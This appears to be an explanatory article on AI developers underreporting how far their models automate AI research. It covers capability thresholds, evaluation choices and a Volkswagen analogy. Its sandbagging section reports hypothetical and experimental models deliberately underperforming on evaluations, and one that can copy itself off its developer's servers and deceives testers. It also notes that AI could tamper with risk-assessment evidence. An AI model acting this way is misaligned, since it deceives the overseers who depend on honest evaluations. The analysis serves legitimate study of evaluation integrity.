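# Strategic underreporting of AI research automation by AI developers

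## How developers measure and report the automation of AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering work of building new AI systems, such as writing training code, designing and running experiments, diagnosing failed training runs and deciding what to try next. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test how much of this work their own models can do and publish some of the results. All three have also tied safety measures to these capabilities.

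The worry is that a model that speeds up AI research will help its makers build a stronger model, which will speed up the research further. OpenAI warns in its rulebook for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that a major acceleration could bring new capabilities and dangers, up to and including loss of human control over the AI system, faster than its present oversight can identify and contain them. Anthropic argues in its equivalent rulebook, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that faster AI research could make every other danger on its list, from biological weapons to sabotage by AI systems, develop very quickly. It adds that AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments, so its staff would have to consider the possibility that the systems had tampered with the evidence.

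Developers also test whether their models could help with biological weapons and hacking, but the best evidence about research automation is held by the developers themselves. An outside biologist with access to a model can try to find out whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. Judging whether AI has sped up research at Google requires information about Google's staff, computing budget and unreleased models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats this as an advantage. It reasons that tests for other risks need a safety margin because somebody else might work harder than the company's testers to draw abilities out of a model. Since anyone else is unlikely to put much more effort into machine-learning research than Google does, the company may use what it knows of its own progress alongside formal tests. This reasoning is fair, but it leaves the most telling evidence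 with the company being assessed.

### Four kinds of evidence

The most visible evidence comes from public benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring that anyone can run. OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and awards medals based on how a model's score compares with the human leaderboard. PaperBench, also from OpenAI, requires a model to rebuild the experiments of a published machine-learning paper from scratch, and a grader scores the attempt against a long rubric. RE-Bench, which the independent testing organisation METR released in November 2024, most closely resembles a day's work in a laboratory.

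One of the seven RE-Bench tasks is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data) without changing the script's behaviour. The AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files by itself, gets a machine with powerful graphics processors and a time limit. Its score depends on the logarithm of the script's running time, rescaled so that the original script scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. For example, if the original took eight minutes and the reference solution took two, a four-minute version would score 0.5, because it achieves one of the two halvings, and a one-minute version would score 1.5. METR had 61 human experts attempt the same set of tasks. The best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the humans with two hours per task, but the humans scored slightly higher with eight hours.

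Those agents are long obsolete, but tests of this design still leave out much of what research involves. They give the agent a goal and a numerical measure of its progress, and they end within a working day. Much research involves choosing a problem that nobody has posed, with feedback that arrives weeks later, if at all. Such benchmarks are therefore mainly useful for showing that a model can't replace researchers. A model that cannot speed up a script, after a serious attempt to get its best work, will not replace the people who do that routinely, but a model that can speed it up might still not replace them.

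Even that one-way inference fails once a benchmark saturates, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Saturation now extends to tests built to be very hard. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning puzzles and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. None of those tests measures AI research, but Anthropic had already reported in February 2026, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research. Those tests no longer helped to rule out the level of autonomy that concerned the company, so it based its finding mainly on a survey of staff.

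Private test suites are a partial solution. A developer can write tasks from its own recent work, keep them out of training data and make them harder as models improve. OpenAI, for example, built a question set from 20 bottlenecks that had each delayed a major internal project by at least a day. Such questions resemble AI research work more closely than a Kaggle competition does. But readers outside the company see a percentage and cannot judge how hard the questions were.

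In a staff survey, the developer asks employees who use a model every day whether it could do a junior colleague's job, or how much faster they work with it. Users notice things that benchmarks miss, such as whether the model can tell that an experiment is pointless. But the samples tend to be tiny (Anthropic's February survey had 16 respondents), and people are poor judges of their own speed. The respondents also work for the company whose obligations depend on their answers.

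Developers can look for signs of automation in overall capability trends. If AI is speeding up research, successive models should be improving faster than they used to. Measuring this requires a single scale that covers many benchmarks and several years, since any one benchmark saturates too soon. The research institute Epoch AI publishes such an index, and OpenAI has its own variant, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November safety documentation, covers this variant under its own heading. Capability trends are limited as a warning because it takes several releases to distinguish an acceleration from noise. Extra chips or staff will also speed up progress, so the developer still has to argue about the cause.

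### The thresholds in force

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safeguards or duties apply. Each of the three companies defined its thresholds in its own terms.

| Developer and level | What counts as crossing it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D (full substitution) | Models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Security projects, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger internal attack testing, risk reports with outside review |
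| Anthropic, automated R&D (dramatic acceleration) | AI capabilities progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of research automation | The same |
| OpenAI, High | The model's effect equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Security controls at OpenAI's "High" standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
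| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3; a safety case before external or high-risk internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4, recommended for the whole field; the same safety case |

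Read literally, Anthropic's wording, in force since 8 July 2026, sets a demanding test for full substitution. The models must replace the "entire set" of research staff, so a system that could do the work of nine in ten would fall short. For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research or engineering and not from more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic had clarified its definition of the threshold in April 2026, a change it said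 did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

"Double the rate" means two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer progressing at double the rate would achieve about 81-fold growth in one year. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic side and computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach 81-fold growth, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

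The acceleration factor, meaning how many times faster capabilities improve than in an earlier baseline period, differs from how much faster staff work. Anthropic itself says that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Experiments still have to wait for chips, so every engineer in a survey could report working twice as fast while the acceleration factor was well below two.

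OpenAI's Critical level implies a fivefold speedup. OpenAI gives the example of completing the step from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. It calls this the lagging indicator, and a superhuman research-scientist agent the leading one. A company whose rate of progress had tripled because of AI would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's lagging one, although the comparison is rough because the baselines differ. Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially accelerating".

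The consequences vary as much as the definitions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier version of the policy, summarizes Anthropic's list in the table as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as public targets and "not hard commitments", and it had launched the security projects by April 2026 in any case. It lists much stronger measures, including security that could hold off well-resourced attackers and controls on what even the chief executive can do with a model, as separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic makes a firmer promise that if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic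 risk is contained.

OpenAI's halt sounds more drastic, and it now has a precedent in cybersecurity, where the same clause applies at the Critical level. In August 2026, the company suspected that its forthcoming model Astra might reach that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training (training by reward for good results) aimed at deployment, and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra* and said that the model required stronger safeguards. It released the model with the new safeguards, and the system card (the document of test results and safety findings that accompanies a model) is dated 3 September. The pause lasted weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when its conditions for ending it were met. A halt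 over self-improvement would presumably work the same way.

Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching levels that most of the text had treated as hypothetical. The company has kept using the existing levels in the meantime, and in November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI also argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said that it was still working out how to codify the practice.

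Before Google DeepMind uses a model that has reached either research level externally, or for high-risk purposes internally, an internal governance body must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The body draws on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is under control. Google DeepMind does not require this review for further development. The company may also decide that weaker protection than the security levels specify is adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.

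### From a score to a published sentence

Readers outside the company usually see all this as a single sentence saying, in effect, that a model does not reach the threshold. That sentence appears in one of two kinds of document. One is the system card, which is published with a particular model. The self-improvement section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has one heading for the tests used to assess the High level and another for "additional informational assessments". It has no heading for Critical-level tests, although the biology and cybersecurity sections do.

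In a periodic risk report, a developer argues how much risk its models pose, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus any internal model that it has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already covered. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of making that determination, even if the model was already in use.

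When a developer runs its research suite on a new model, it must decide which tools, how many attempts, and how much computing time to give the model. This effort to draw out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and too little of it can give a strong model a low score. Google DeepMind says that it seeks to apply "appropriate" tooling and computing power, and OpenAI says that its elicitation is designed to detect the threshold levels, but neither statement specifies how much elicitation is required.

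None of the thresholds in the table includes a benchmark score, so a developer whose model beats the expert solution on most tasks still needs a rule for deciding whether the model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are set lower so that a model should reach them before it reaches the actual level. They may be based on test results, expert opinion or other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the actual level. If the model is still far from it and the risk is acceptable, the response may include resetting the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, since early alert thresholds are guesses, but it also means that a high score prompts an assessment without settling whether the model has reached the actual level. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations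 will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

The suite in this example is close to saturated, so the developer turns to its other evidence. Most staff in the survey say that the model could not replace a colleague. The capability trend has steepened, to perhaps one and a half times the old slope, but the company also bought many chips that year. Somebody must decide how much of the steepening to credit to AI, whether the slope will reach twice the old one, and what the pace would have been without AI help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's definition contains the words "expect", "likely", "plausible" and "substantially", and honest assessors could disagree about how to apply each of them. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI's High level depends on an imagined comparison with a capable assistant in 2024.

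The people who decide these questions work for the developer. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the result, but their approval is required only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risks other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations on safeguards, which senior management can accept or reject with oversight from a board committee.

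Critics have focused on this stage. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a mostly favourable review of the latest version, complains that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* goes further and argues that independent bodies should make the threshold decisions. Its best evidence comes from the GPT-5.5 system card, in which outside organisations had tested the model's biological and cyber abilities but none had tested self-improvement. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defined what would make a research agent "superhuman", given that models already beat people at many narrow tasks. That objection is hard to answer, but the proposal for independent decisions is less practical than it looks, because an independent body would need access to the developer's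 staff, logs and unreleased models to make the decision any better.

In the final step, drafting the report, the developer reduces a range of scores, a divided survey and a disputed trend to a yes or a no, and chooses how much of the underlying evidence to publish. Anthropic allows itself to redact material for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and to showing the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. It must commission a full outside review if a risk report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Company officers or its oversight bodies decide whether both conditions hold. If Anthropic finds that no model has reached the threshold, it therefore has no automatic duty to have an outsider check that finding.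 The Trust can still request a review, and Anthropic says it is working towards making outside review its regular practice.

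## What counts as strategic underreporting

A developer strategically underreports when it publishes a result lower than its own evidence indicates, knows that the result is too low, and publishes it to gain from readers believing it. All three conditions must hold, so a finding that is doubtful only because of a weak test, a clumsy summary or a trade secret does not qualify. A "result" here is any published finding about AI research automation, such as a benchmark score, an estimate of the acceleration factor, or a bare statement that a model has not reached a threshold.

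Underreporting is judged against the developer's own evidence because nobody knows the most that a model could do. Users often find ways to get better work out of a model months after its release. Their discoveries may show that the original results were too low, but the developer did not misreport abilities it had not yet found.

Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of research tasks, and its developer expects the next model, still in training, to complete 80%. The developer publishes the 40% figure but not the forecast, partly to avoid attention. It knows more than it has published and benefits from withholding it, but the published figure matches its evidence about the model it tested. This is only caution, and counting it as strategic underreporting would require companies to publish guesses.

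Suppose the testing team gave the model poor tools and recorded a score of 40%, while engineers elsewhere in the company, using better tools, saw it complete 70% of much the same work. The published 40% is lower than the company's evidence as a whole supports, and the company benefits from a low figure. But if nobody compared the two figures, the under-elicitation was an honest mistake. Clerical errors can also create a gap between what a company publishes and its evidence. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarized the staff survey in its February risk report, and a miscount like that is not evidence of intent.

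Whether a report is dishonest depends on what the people who decide its contents know. If a manager has seen both figures and approves the 40%, the report is dishonest, because the manager knows that figure is too low. In a company with thousands of employees, somebody will usually have more accurate information than the published report contains, but an engineer who has seen the 70% and never sees the draft does not make the report dishonest.

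That manager may still have a reason unrelated to the threshold. Perhaps the 70% came from an unreleased tool or from work on a customer's confidential data, and publishing the figure would expose the tool or the data. The company gains from this secrecy too, so the definition specifies a gain from readers *believing* the lower figure. A company that wants to stay below a threshold loses if readers correctly guess 70%, whereas a company that is hiding a tool does not.

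A developer's motive matters because careless and deliberate underreporting need different remedies. Better tools and training would help a weak testing team, but a company that hides good results would also hide the results it got with better tools. A false figure misleads readers equally in both cases, which is a good reason to report every gap, including those with innocent explanations.

### Sandbagging by developers and by models

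Researchers who study misleading test results usually speak of sandbagging, which either a developer or a model can do. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter et al., 2025) defines it as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation" and notes that either the developer or the AI system may have an incentive to make an evaluation understate what the system can do.

In an earlier explanation of the concept, the researchers illustrated the difference with an imaginary company, WordMill. Its own tests show that its model Mill-1 is far better than people at changing political opinions. Before launch, the model has to pass a persuasion test run by European regulators. WordMill knows which test they use and arranges for Mill-1 to do badly on it, so the developer is sandbagging. A later model, Mill-2, has developed its own goals and can copy itself off the company's servers. When WordMill tests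 for that ability, Mill-2 deceives the company by making deliberate mistakes, so in this case the model is sandbagging.

The case of Mill-3 is less clear. WordMill trains it to value profit, among other things, and the training data happens to include documents explaining that evaluations are expensive and that models have to stay below certain scores. Mill-3 infers that a low score would save the company money, and underperforms. The researchers count this as sandbagging by the model and leave the developer's role open. On the definition used here, WordMill is not strategically underreporting as long as it doesn't know what Mill-3 is doing. If it found out and published the low score anyway, it would be strategically underreporting, even though the model chose to underperform.

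The researchers also gave examples that fall outside the term. Mill-4 scores low because its training data accidentally included weaker models' wrong answers, so nobody intended the result. Mill-5 does badly on a Python-only programming test, and people later discover that it is excellent in other languages. It did its best on the test, and the mistake was treating its Python score as a measure of programming in general. The case would be different if WordMill had known about the other languages and chosen a Python test for that reason.

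Van der Weij and colleagues then tested whether sandbagging is technically possible. They got language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to score low on selected tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general, harmless tests. Normal scores on other tests therefore don't prove that a low score is genuine. A developer that wanted a model to look weak at AI research would not have to make it look weak at everything else.

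*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, points out that the models in these experiments were following instructions to underperform. This limits what the experiments can show about whether models choose to sandbag on their own. It does not weaken them as evidence about developers, because a developer that wanted a low score would also instruct the model to underperform.

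Many later works use "sandbagging" only for models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it as AI models intentionally underperforming to obscure their true capabilities. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) does the same, and warns that a model able to suppress its abilities could evade the capability thresholds in laws and safety policies. A company could also evade these thresholds, but these definitions don't show that the word has been used for companies too.

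The two possibilities need different checks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A model's reasoning is unlikely to reveal a decision that managers made before the test. The checklist covers the company's conduct, but its value depends on the company answering truthfully.

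Sandbagging by the developer compromises the test itself. Strategic underreporting also covers cases where a developer runs a good test, records a high score, and then publishes a statement that leads readers to expect a low one.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The carmaker Volkswagen indisputably met all three conditions, because it admitted the facts. In 2006, its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to apply. According to the company's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, supervisors realized that they could not build an engine that met the limits and also attracted enough customers. The engineers instead wrote software that recognized the standard driving pattern of the official laboratory test, ran the emission controls properly during the test, and cut them back on the road.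 The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000 and their emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard.

Volkswagen benefited from reporting low emissions, much as an AI developer can benefit from reporting that a model is below a capability threshold. The cars' real emissions were far higher than the reported ones. The evidence that Volkswagen knew goes back to the autumn of 2006, when engineers objected to the software and raised the matter with the head of engine development. He decided to continue and told those at the meeting, in effect, not to get caught. The admissions also show the purpose clearly, because supervisors knew that if they disclosed the software, regulators would refuse the certificates Volkswagen needed to sell any of the cars.

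Proving intent took much longer than measuring the gap. In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had tested the company's cars on the road and found emissions far above the laboratory figures. Supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year, employees gave regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults, and proposed fixes for them. An outsider with only the road measurements could not have ruled out those explanations.

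Regulators asked increasingly specific questions and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015, supervisors approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting with California officials. An employee at the meeting ignored the script and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the software two weeks later. By then, some employees had begun destroying documents, many of which the company later recovered forensically and gave to investigators.

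AI research automation is harder to check than Volkswagen's emissions at every stage. Volkswagen had to meet a numerical limit in a test designed by the government, while AI developers write their own thresholds and choose most of the tests. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust with portable equipment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* notes that one settlement required the company to test cars in use with the same type of equipment that had exposed its cheating. Outsiders can't measure a developer's research department this way. Even evidence of a gap between reported and actual automation, which was easy to get in the Volkswagen case, usually has to come from the developer's own files.

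### Harder cases

Volkswagen gave regulators false information, but a company can also mislead with a true statement. Suppose that a developer's threshold is an acceleration factor of two, its central estimate is 1.97, and it publishes only "less than two". (The numbers come from a real case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR derived 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of an Anthropic risk report whose public version put the speedup below two.) A reader who knows only that the factor is between one (no acceleration) and two might reasonably guess 1.5. The developer's estimate is 0.47 higher, which is almost half the distance from no acceleration to the threshold.

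The phrase also hides how uncertain the finding is. If the errors in such an estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is about a 44% chance that the true factor is above two. The developer has then reported a nearly even chance as a plain negative. A true phrase can therefore satisfy the first condition if the developer could foresee what readers would conclude from it.

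A developer may have innocent reasons to write "less than two". Its staff may distrust the second decimal place, 1.97 may be the highest of several indicators, or a lawyer may have insisted on using the policy's wording. Successive drafts would be the best evidence of the real reason. If an early draft said "about two" and a manager changed it to "less than two", with a comment about the consequences of crossing the threshold, there would be little doubt that the underreporting was strategic. Past reports are also evidence. A developer that published "1.4" in the spring and "less than two" in the autumn would need to explain why it stopped giving decimals as the figure neared the threshold.

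A developer may also hold back a result to keep it from rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and its readers know that evidence is missing. If Anthropic's explanation is accurate, this is secrecy that the definition excludes, because Anthropic's stated aim does not depend on anyone believing a lower figure.

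But rivals can learn something from the figure alone. If one laboratory reveals that AI has tripled its rate of progress, the others learn that heavy investment in automated research speeds up progress, even if they learn nothing about the methods. A developer might publish a low estimate to keep them from concluding this. It would then gain from a false belief, so its conduct would meet the definition even if it had no thought of avoiding safety duties. An investigator would want to see the recorded reason for each deletion, and whether the developer deleted signs of weakness as readily as signs of strength. An evaluator who has read the full version could also say whether the public version leads to the same conclusion.

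A test that nobody ran is harder to classify, because at first there seems to be no evidence that the published result could understate. Laboratories skip tests for ordinary reasons, including cost, deadlines and a shortage of staff who know how to run them. The GPT-6.2 system card, for example, has no heading for Critical-level self-improvement tests, but that does not show whether OpenAI ran them or, if it did not, why.

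Suppose a company's head of testing expects a model to pass a demanding research test and mentions this to a senior manager, who says to drop the test. The company later announces that it has "no evidence" that the model can do such work. But the head of testing based that expectation on something, perhaps a trial run or months of watching the model at work, and that is evidence. The announcement understates the ability that this evidence indicates, so the case counts as strategic underreporting.

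In law, this kind of avoidance is called willful ignorance. The fine calculation in Volkswagen's plea agreement relied on a US sentencing rule that counts against a large company if a senior person took part in an offence, condoned it or was "willfully ignorant" of it. That rule concerns ignorance of a crime, and it is an open question whether similar reasoning would extend to ignorance of a test score. The useful evidence of avoidance would be the testing plan, the date and author of the cancellation, and any staff forecast of the score. Cost would look like a weak excuse if the company had paid that month for an equally expensive test that it expected the model to fail.

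Developers can also move the threshold. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. GovAI points out that under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model reached that threshold. The new policy kept a single, higher threshold, based on compressing two years of progress into one. That month, Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research.

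Rewriting a threshold does not lower any result, even if the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic also published the new text and gave reasons for it. According to GovAI's summary, one reason was that the old thresholds had such burdensome consequences that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. If that is right, the change removed a duty, but it also removed a reason to underreport. A developer would meet the definition if it knew that its model had reached the old threshold and then announced that the model was "still below the research threshold" without mentioning that the threshold had changed.

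To settle the matter, an investigator would look for an internal assessment against the old wording and for the date work on the new wording began. A rewrite that began a year before the model existed is unlikely to have been prompted by the model. Anthropic should have such records. In an earlier dispute about changed commitments, covered in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson said the company has a defined process for amending the policy, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. Minutes of that process would show who approved a change and when, but they would show the motive only if someone had stated it candidly in the meeting.

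In the last case, a testing team lowers its model's reported scores without lying. The team hopes the model will stay below the threshold because that would save everyone a lot of work. It checks surprisingly high scores for mistakes and finds some, such as a fault in the automatic grader or test questions that had leaked into the training data. Nobody checks the low scores, because they seem plausible. Suppose half of the scores are checked and each of those drops by eight points. The average then falls by four points, even though every correction was justified. Faults that lowered other scores remain because nobody looked for them.

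Everyone on this team believes the final figure, so the knowledge condition fails and the underreporting is not strategic, although it affects readers in much the same way. But if a team member tells the managers in writing that the team only rechecks high scores, and the managers publish the average without further checks, they can no longer say they did not know. The objections that Volkswagen engineers raised in 2006 put their supervisors in the same position.

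The relevant evidence is therefore a log of which results the team rechecked, any rules for rechecking written before it saw the scores, and any dissent that reached the people who approved the report. The company could also ask staff with no stake in the outcome to judge the same evidence without knowing the official conclusion. If they consistently arrive at a higher figure, the original team was biased, though possibly in good faith. If nobody kept a log or objected in writing, an outsider may be unable to tell sincere self-persuasion from deception by people who were careful about what they wrote down.

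## Choices in testing and wording that lower a result

A developer can lower a published result without falsifying anything, because every test involves choices with several defensible answers. Someone has to decide how many tries a model gets, how much computing it may use, what to do when it cheats and how to describe the outcome. A developer that wanted a low result could each time choose whichever defensible option lowers it most.

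### Number of attempts

Suppose a developer's alert threshold is solving 50% of a set of AI research tasks, and its new model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a single attempt. Now suppose the testers allow eight independent attempts and count a task as solved when any of them works. The chance that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the model's expected score is about 83%.

| Attempts allowed per task | Expected score | Against the 50% threshold |
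|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Below |
| 3 | 49% | Just below |
| 4 | 59% | Above |
| 8 | 83% | Well above |

The 83% figure is fair when someone can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one. If the task is to speed up a training script, an engineer can run all eight versions and keep the fastest one that still works. The 20% figure is fair when attempts are expensive or hard to judge. No laboratory will launch eight month-long training runs to find out which plan was right, and an engineer with eight confidently worded explanations of a failed experiment may not be able to pick the correct one.

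Changing which of a model's answers count can lower its score, but the effect varies by benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run and gave credit if any answer was right. When they rescored the runs without feedback, using only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, because models that found a correct solution stayed with it. In a small pilot, using a second AI model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

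The 83% also assumes that the model has the same 20% chance of solving every task. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others will score 20% however often it tries. Real models fall between these two cases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so more attempts could hardly have raised its score beyond two-thirds. An outsider who knows only the single-attempt average can't work out the eight-attempt score.

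### Computing budget and tools

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Increasing the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised FrontierMath scores by about 12 percentage points on average. The two software benchmarks seemed much less sensitive to the budget. Going beyond the top of evaluators' usual range added 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro.

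But the normal range of token budgets is wide, from about half a million to 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the software tasks by about 25%. A developer could therefore test at the low end, truthfully call its budget typical, and publish a considerably lower score.

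A small token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled human needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. A small budget therefore lowers a model's measured time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

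Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the same holds for AI research tasks, a developer that kept one small budget for every generation would underestimate how fast its models were improving. The error would matter for any threshold based on the acceleration factor.

Tools can affect a model's test results as much as computing power can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work), it exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can show that a model has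 an ability but not that it lacks one, since nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have drawn out a model's full ability.

Scaffolds still make a difference on AI research tasks with models much newer than GPT-4 Turbo. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of what might be limiting its results and runs experiments to test each possible cause. It won medals in 70.7% of the MLE-bench competitions with 24 hours per task and 76.0% with 48. The agent was also tested on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve an existing model through further training. With the cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash writing the code and Gemini 3.1 Pro supervising, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Code running the much more expensive Opus 4.7.

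Specialized tools don't always help, however. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial coding agents, each tuned for its maker's models, with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, essentially no difference, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed its result. A developer's use of a general-purpose scaffold is therefore weak evidence that it was trying to get a low score.

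The effects of tools and computation are also hard to separate. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffolds that scored higher on a set of puzzles also used more tokens, so part of the gain may have come from extra reasoning. The highest effort setting is not always the best. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, Opus 5.5 at a middle setting reached 61% of the top score at a tenth of the cost, and some models did not improve with more effort. The most informative format is a curve of scores against computation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) adopted this format, showing results at several levels of reasoning effort. If scores are still rising at the highest level tested, the model could probably do better with more computation.

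### The version of the model

A developer often uses a newer or less restricted model internally than the one it is about to release. The internal model matters more for AI research automation because the company's own researchers work with it. An accurate test of the released model can still miss the system that is speeding up research. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

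A single product name can cover several versions. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in development) of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish; the checkpoint in AISI's initial evaluation had not. A report on "Claude Mythos Preview" could truthfully have given either result. METR labels the version on its time-horizon chart "early," which helps avoid this ambiguity and may be meant to.

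Developers have an ordinary reason to test early checkpoints, because a thorough evaluation takes weeks and the release date is usually fixed. An early result becomes misleading if training continues and nobody repeats the most important tests on the final model.

### Which tasks count

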